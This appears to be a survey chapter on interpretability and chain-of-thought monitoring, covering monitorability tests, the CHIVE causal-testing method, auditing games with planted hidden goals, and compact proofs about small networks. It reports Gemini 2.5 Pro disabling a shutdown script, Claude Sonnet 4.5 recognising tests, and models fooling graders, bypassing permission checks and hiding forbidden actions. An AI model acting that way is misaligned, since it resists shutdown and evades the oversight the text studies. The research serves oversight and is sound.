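In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replaced simple hints with clues that took several steps to work out. The models then nearly always wrote out the steps. METR concluded that a chain of thought can contain enough for a monitor to catch a behaviour even if it leaves out much else. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that year.

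This is a strong argument about long calculations, but it assumes that the behaviour people worry about requires a long calculation, that people or monitors can read the result, and that the text remains the only route back to the first layer. Researchers have already built experimental models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Davies and Bearman note media reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped transformer", which runs through some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

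### What the necessary text can leave out

Even if a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain may omit something that influenced that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with difficult diagnoses. In the main example, the model Qwen3-8B received 22 facts about a patient and had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers counted the chain as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one.

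For the cases they analysed, they then removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand chains with and without it. Using the same formula as in the hint example, they calculated that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required a chain of thought, and that a record entry about the hormone thyroxine had influenced at least 24%. A second model read the chains and almost never found either fact used in the reasoning. On another set of medical cases, the chains also often left out the influence of age and sex.

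The facts might have affected the answer separately from the chain, after most of the reasoning was done. To check, Bürger and colleagues took chains written without a fact, found the point at which the model settled on an answer, and restored the fact there while keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the chain, by changing what the model wrote. The model used these chains, but they were incomplete because they did not name the fact as a cause.

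The result concerns harmless medical questions and models with at most 31 billion parameters. It does not contradict METR's finding, because a small bias spread over many steps differs from a clue that requires several steps of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to appear in the text if the model must devote enough consecutive steps to it. If they are right, a monitor is more likely to notice a long plan than a bias.

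### How much the newest models can do without writing

Language models have become able to do much longer calculations without writing out their reasoning in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured this as a time horizon, the time people need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the horizon for competition mathematics without a chain of thought was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

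*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers told Astra to give its final answer immediately and confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. Here are some of its scores, with those of the earlier GPT-5.5:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 pattern puzzles | 28% | 92% |
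| Questions about cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

The researchers estimate that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the central estimate for the short-answer tasks was two and a half hours. The horizon for getting 80% of answers right was only about a minute and a half with the imaginary tasks included.

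Anthropic also finds that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The argument that long calculations need text may still hold, but these results mean it applies to fewer problems. A model that can do half an hour's worth of human mathematics without writing out its reasoning can also make many ordinary decisions that way, such as whether to approve a loan.

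### How much a monitor can learn from the text

OpenAI measured what a monitor could infer from Astra's chains of thought, using tests developed by Guan, Wang and colleagues. Astra performed a task, and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer, which steps it had taken to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated on a programming task. In some runs the monitor saw only the chain of thought, in others only Astra's actions and final output, and in others both.

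The score is the share of real cases that the monitor recognises multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that recognises 90% of real cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none.

Astra's chains scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in two others. In one of those two, information added to health questions shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains seemed unrelated to that information. Astra mentioned the information in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Averaged over all the tests, a monitor given only actions and outputs also did better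 with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but one given everything generally did worse.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Astra's result weakens one reason for trusting chains of thought, which was that earlier models had little control over what they wrote there, but it is not evidence that Astra's ordinary chains are misleading. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company has seen no evidence of Astra concealing reasoning within unrelated text, which fits the idea that a long calculation still has to appear in some readable form.

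Models' written reasoning is also becoming somewhat harder to read. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. Outsiders often see only a summary of the reasoning, and in UK AISI's tests on long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Davies and Bearman also found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests and definitions, so the published results do not show which company's chains of thought reveal most. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to report on monitorability. Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026)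 that one of those colleagues was OpenAI's chief scientist.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the change to ordinary improvements in models. Models that predict text better before reasoning training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

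## Testing explanations by what they predict

The true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so people can't check an explanation against it. This is true of highlighted pixels, attribution graphs and chains of thought. But an explanation often implies a prediction that people can test. For example, if a model refused an applicant because of her debts, it should approve her with smaller ones, and anyone who can run the model can check this.

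An explanation has *counterfactual simulatability* if it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. To measure this, researchers show some predictors only the original input and output, show others the explanation as well, and compare how accurately the two groups predict the model's response to changed inputs. The difference in accuracy is called uplift. A true explanation gives no uplift if it only repeats what the predictors can already see.

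Until recently, most tests of this kind used planted hints, as many tests of written reasoning do. These tests have one known cause and one known effect, so good results may not carry over to other behaviour. Hase and Potts found in 2026 that a method that gained 35 percentage points on hints gained only 2 on more general questions.

### How CHIVE finds causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their program, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. It has four steps:

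1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour in a single response.
3. Opus runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how many of them show the behaviour.
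4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and CHIVE keeps only well-supported ones.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the result is a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. These are some of the experiments that CHIVE ran:

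| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only min, to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename only max, to "a" | 17% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the program | 93% |

The names misled Gemma, and mostly when both were present. The rest of the program made little difference.

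The same method can expose a false reason in a chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues base their claims only on measured results, because Opus's written explanations are often convincing but may be wrong. A typical claim is "renaming the parameters would change how often the error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they concern edits that Opus had selected as worth trying. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations led to 4,433 claims. The researchers kept 1,294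 of these after balancing true and false claims and removing those with vague causes, effects that did not recur, or edits that changed several things at once.

### Whether reading activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read each original conversation and estimate the probability that a claim about it was true. In some runs, Opus could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

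- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activation vector at a chosen token in ordinary sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a chosen token, with a label for each.

The natural-language autoencoder is the newest of these. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that researchers cannot check a description directly because they do not know what the activation encodes, so they judge it by how accurately the second copy rebuilds the vector. A description can pass this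 test without identifying which part of the activation affected the model's answer.

Each score below is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing at random would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
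| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation alone, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement for Qwen3-8B either, or when they allowed two or ten calls instead of five. They also let Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

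The tools changed the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better. When a user asked for a small model to run a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so Opus correctly predicted that the recommendation would not change.

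In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Overall, the natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

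The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which Opus could already see in the conversation. But the descriptions Opus had requested stated the causal link between the two for only three of 479 true claims.

One possible reason is that an activation records what a network has computed, while the weights determine what happens to it next. In the two-unit distance network, someone who knows only that h1 is 3 cannot tell how changing h1 would affect the output. Karvonen and colleagues consider this explanation, but also the possibility that activations contain the causal information but current tools miss it. They did not allow patching, because changing the activations would have come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against findings that rest on patching, such as the swap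 from Texas to California.

### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, but Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not apply there. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, and a model may represent such behaviour more distinctly. System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, rather than about what would have changed its behaviour.

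Learning that a model considered its bypass of a permission check legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it considered doing so illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools added nothing to predictions of this kind, about what a model would do in a changed situation. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also point out that most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader could have worked out from the transcript alone.

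Some researchers defend the tools as a source of ideas to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which predate that work, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, each model listed the published cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that ideas from a tool should be compared with what a capable model would guess without it.

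### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to produce training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about the models' own responses. Both models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, and now do so about as well as Opus 4.8. They also improved on hint tests, which the training had not targeted. In one test, a user gave an opinion on a moral dispute, and Qwen3-8B had to say whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, it always said yes. After training, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not.

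Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed, so accurate self-prediction does not mean that the models learned to introspect. An earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction, but only on hints.

Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour worked less well. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so although they helped weaker models predict what Qwen would do, they made stronger models' predictions less accurate. Someone judging the explanations by how convincing they sounded would probably have thought the training had worked.

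### Tests with a planted answer

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden habit or goal, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The researchers know the right answer because they planted it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective, and three of the four teams that investigated the model found it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that sparse autoencoders can help with this kind of task.

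Later versions use AI agents as auditors and plant other things, such as secret knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a natural-language autoencoder were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without one. They could succeed even without the model's training data. This matters because an auditor with the training data might find the planted goal just by searching the data, and outsiders rarely have that data for a commercial model.

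Tools that did not help with CHIVE's claims may help in these games because a planted goal puts something unusual in the activations. For example, researchers trained one model to keep a secret word. An auditor could look for concepts that were active just before the model began its reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation. That strategy would not explain Gemma's mistake about random numbers, where the question was whether the names max and min had caused the mistake. The names were in the prompt and the wrong range was in the response, so there was no foreign concept to find.

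Success in an auditing game is therefore good evidence that a tool can detect unusual content, but weak evidence that it can identify causes. It may even overstate how well the tool detects real problems. Karvonen and colleagues cite research showing that how easily a planted behaviour can be found depends strongly on the training method used to plant it. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might stand out less. Auditing games are more realistic than CHIVE's test in one way, though, because the auditors have to discover what is wrong with the model, whereas CHIVE gives the predictor both the behaviour and a possible cause.

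### DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and mainly measured how accurately these rebuilt activations from a few features. The team now thinks this was a mistake. Nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful, even though a lower error looked like progress.

The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected a classifier using a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team still finds them useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose.

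Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this advice. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The DeepMind team warns that side effects of such interventions are hard to rule out.

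Researchers did not always need to look inside the model to test an explanation. In one DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. It may have done so because it wanted to survive, but its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the input, as CHIVE did. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

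### Two leading teams change their aims

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a measurable version of it in current models, and tries the simplest methods first. One of its suggested tasks is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, much as in CHIVE's test.

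The team's two main reasons were that models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating for safety, such as recognising when they were being tested, and that progress on complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and when researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated. The team described ambitious work as one bet among several and did not call for it to stop. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been blunter in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to Wiblin's summary, he thought the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

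Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has to investigate why.

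Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was thinking or which parts of the situation drove its decision, and considers both natural questions for interpretability. But CHIVE tested the second question and found that tools that read activations did not help answer it. Anthropic's investigators will probably also need to intervene on the prompt or on the model's activations.

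### The case for the older aim

Some researchers think the field is giving up too soon. One argued in a comment on the DeepMind announcement that scientists can hardly ever foresee how a major breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The DeepMind team had anticipated such objections in its essay. It agreed that they might be right and that some researchers should keep doing open-ended work, but said this work already appeals more to researchers, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good with something practical.

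*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how practical tasks measure success. Methods that look inside a model take extra work but are judged by the same score as methods that don't, so the research that continues is whatever scores well, even if nobody understands the model any better. The essay adds that natural-language autoencoders don't provide understanding either, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up.

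This is a fair warning about what researchers might neglect, but it doesn't justify trusting an explanation that predicts nothing. The DeepMind team also accepts prediction as a test of understanding. For example, if researchers claim that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should stop the refusals.

Others argue that full understanding has become more realistic. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons in 2023, even by its most generous measure. He now considers most neurons readable, and wants AI agents to run many experiments on the neurons and circuits of the original network. If he is right, that weakens two of DeepMind's reasons for changing course, slow progress and the errors of sparse autoencoders. But researchers would still have to show that readable neurons help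 them predict what the whole model does.

The original case for reverse-engineering also included the hope, held by Elhage and colleagues, of anticipating safety problems in models that did not yet exist, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. CHIVE can't do this, because it starts from behaviour that has already appeared in at least 30% of responses to a prompt.

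Prediction tests can also miss rare exceptions, such as the single pair of readings for which the altered altimeter program returns zero. Someone who read the whole program would find that pair.

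## Using knowledge of the mechanism to prove guarantees

Verifiers fail on large networks mainly because they have too many cases to check, and knowing how a network works can reduce the number. Suppose a network consists of 30 copies of the two-unit distance network. Each copy receives its own pair of inputs between 0 and 1, and the network adds up the results:

y = |x1 − x2| + |x3 − x4| + … + |x59 − x60|

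An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds the sum of the larger input from each pair. Linear bounds are too loose for this, as they were for a single pair, so the verifier has to consider which input in each pair is larger. Checking every combination for all 30 pairs would take 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. But no weight connects one pair to another, so the engineer can have the verifier check each pair separately. That takes two cases per pair, or 60 in total. For n pairs, the number of cases falls from 2ⁿ to 2n.

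The engineer can see this structure at a glance because the connecting weights are exactly zero. In a trained network, someone first has to discover the structure, and it is usually only approximate.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers they had trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layer. The 151 models in the main experiment averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

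The researchers worked out how one model did the task and confirmed that the others did it the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies what it attends to. For the inputs 12, 50, 7 and 48, 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48 and vastly more than the other two, so the model outputs 50.

Their proofs have two parts. A program calculates a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any model of this design, this number cannot be higher than the model's true accuracy. People write the argument only once, so the length of a proof depends mainly on how many steps the program takes. The explanation of the model guides the program's design. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the worst possible values. The usual test of a circuit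 is less strict, since it replaces everything outside the circuit with average values.

| Proof | Knowledge used | Arithmetic steps | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The cubic proof relies on attention mixing its inputs in proportion to their weights. To cover the input 12, 50, 7, 48, it checks inputs made up of only 12, 50 and 48, and inputs made up of only 7, 50 and 48. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original input right. With ten numbers instead of four, the brute-force proof would have to cover about 10¹⁸ inputs, while the cubic proof would need only about six times as much computation as it does for four.

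The shorter proofs also rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They avoid checking every combination of three numbers, but they have to make more worst-case assumptions. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof methods, and the shorter proofs generally required more understanding and guaranteed less. One short proof that used a cruder approximation guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy.

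The explanation fitted some of the 151 models better than others, because a single pattern based on size accounted for more of their attention scores. Proofs of the same length tended to guarantee a higher accuracy for these models. For the method with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation between models. A proof can therefore be used to grade an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and considered compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account.

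The cubic proof uses only a small part of the explanation, yet it needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force. Using the rest of the explanation reduced the arithmetic by another factor of 16 but lowered the proven accuracy by 25 percentage points. This second reduction grows with the number of possible tokens, so it would be much larger for a model with a language model's vocabulary.

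### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call structureless errors, the small parts of a network that look like noise and that nobody can explain. Suppose training the network with 30 pairs left a stray weight of 0.001 or −0.001 on every connection that should be zero. Each unit then has 58 stray weights, which can shift its total by up to 0.058, and the 60 units together might shift the output by up to 3.48. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.02. But we can't assume in a proof that they cancel, so the bound has to allow for a shift of 3.48.

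In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. Replacing the product with one simple pattern introduced only a small error. To save more computation, they tried replacing each matrix with a simple pattern before multiplying. They then had to assume that the errors from the four replacements combined in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

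Gross and colleagues doubt that better interpretability will eventually explain the leftovers. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why noise in one layer fails to grow in the next. If they are right, a researcher could understand everything in a network that can be understood and still be unable to write a short proof about it.

### Explanations that pass and fail

Compact proofs have helped settle a disagreement between two research teams that had published conflicting explanations of how certain networks work. The networks receive two ways of reordering five objects and have to output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure in the weights that both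 teams had missed. They tested their own explanation and one of the earlier ones by turning them into proofs.

Their program takes a network's weights and a written explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the program proves that the lead in the real network differs by at most 3. The right answer must then lead by at least 2 points in the real network. The program counts the pairs for which it can prove that the right answer leads. If the explanation is wrong, the proven accuracy may be low, but the proof is still valid.

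Using the new explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. They could prove nothing about most of the other networks, and found that many of these worked differently from the explanation. With the earlier explanation they tested, they could prove nothing about any of the 100 networks.

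Interventions on the network had supported that earlier explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. In this case, a proof was a much stricter test than an intervention. A failed proof is weaker evidence, though, because the program written from the explanation may be more pessimistic than necessary.

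Neither of these tasks involved a transformer's MLP layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one in networks that add two numbers and start again from zero at 59, like a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers knew what went into the MLP layer and what came out, but not how its 512 units turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that each unit computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so that the units together approximate the integral

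∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

over all angles φ from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. Each unit supplies the rectangle at its own angle φ. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

The slope of the curve is never more than 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the true area. Yip and colleagues could therefore bound the error for all 3,481 pairs of inputs in a single pass through the units. In their main network, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is still informative, because a layer that output nothing would have an error of 100%, but it does not guarantee that the network adds correctly. It is larger than the actual error partly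 because errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel to some extent, and the researchers had no quick way to calculate how much.

### Building proofs from a replacement network

People had to write the arguments for these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a way to build them automatically from a replacement network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

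ε(ℓ) ≤ K(ℓ) × ε(ℓ−1) + t(ℓ)

Here ε(ℓ) is the largest possible error at layer ℓ, K(ℓ) is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and t(ℓ) is the new error that the layer adds. If each layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the error after 30 layers is more than 10 million.

The researchers tested this on a small language model that writes simple stories. The bound was useful for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. They traced part of the new error to neurons that respond to several features at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the rebuilt activations stayed almost as accurate. This reduces t(ℓ), but later layers can still magnify the remaining error.

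### Circuits that provably match the network

Another approach is to take a circuit and prove that it behaves like the full network. The four-unit network that answers yes when two bits differ shows why testing a few inputs is not enough. The circuit of h1 and h2, which compare the bits, gives the right answer for all four pairs when h3 and h4, which count the ones, are set to zero. But if both inputs are 0.5, the full network outputs 1/2 and answers yes, while the circuit outputs 0 and answers no.

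The circuit also depends on which values a researcher substitutes for those of the other units. Suppose both bits are 1, so the right answer is no. If the researcher sets h3 and h4 to the values they have when the bits are 1 and 0, the output becomes 1/2 and the answer changes to yes.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a guarantee against each problem. A circuit is *input-robust* if, for every input in a stated region, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output when everything outside the circuit is fixed at constant values. It is *patching-robust* if its output stays within δ when the parts outside the circuit take any values that inputs from a stated region could produce.

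Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so to prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues place the network and the circuit side by side and connect both to the same input. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, treats the pair as one larger network and tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the network and the circuit receive separate inputs, and the network's run supplies the activations for the parts outside the circuit.

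To find a circuit, their program starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time. It keeps a part out only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still matches. They compared this with the same search using a test on sampled inputs instead of a proof. They made 100 circuits per dataset with each method, and then checked how many were input-robust:

| Dataset | Size: sampling | Size: proof | Robust: sampling | Robust: proof | Time: sampling | Time: proof |
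|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 s | 50 min |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet runway images | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

The 100% is guaranteed by design, because the program accepts only circuits that the verifier has proved robust. More interestingly, these circuits were only slightly larger, so a few extra or different parts were enough to turn a circuit that worked on samples into one that worked throughout the region. For patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed, and the searches with proofs took between 3 and 90 minutes. The networks tested were small image networks, and the input regions were small neighbourhoods like those in the verification contest.

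### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, because small circuits are easier to read. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a network that has six parts and two input bits, x1 and x2. It combines its parts with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The parts are

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
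- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The two copies of x1 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, so the network simply outputs x2.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
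| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

Removing any one part of the circuit v1, v2, v3 breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which works by itself. A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at such a circuit because adding a part to a working circuit may break it, as adding v2 to v1 does. Hadad and colleagues prove that this kind of search always leads to a subset-minimal circuit if the circuit is both input-robust and patching-robust, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs counts as allowed.

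Finding the smallest circuit takes more work. The method looks for small groups of parts such that every working circuit includes at least one part from each group, and then for the smallest set that overlaps with every group. Sufficient and contrastive explanations of a decision are related in the same way.

A circuit can be proven minimal without being the only correct explanation. The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} have no part in common, yet both reproduce the network's output on every input. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and provable circuits likewise certify behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit, and that both methods still work only on small models.

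### Proofs about parts of language models

Some researchers have begun to prove things about individual parts of language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in GPT-2, including two that detect the repeated name in the sentence about Mary and John. They took 60 similar sentences and allowed every number in the representation of each word to change by up to 0.0005. They proved that one head would keep attending most to the same word in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

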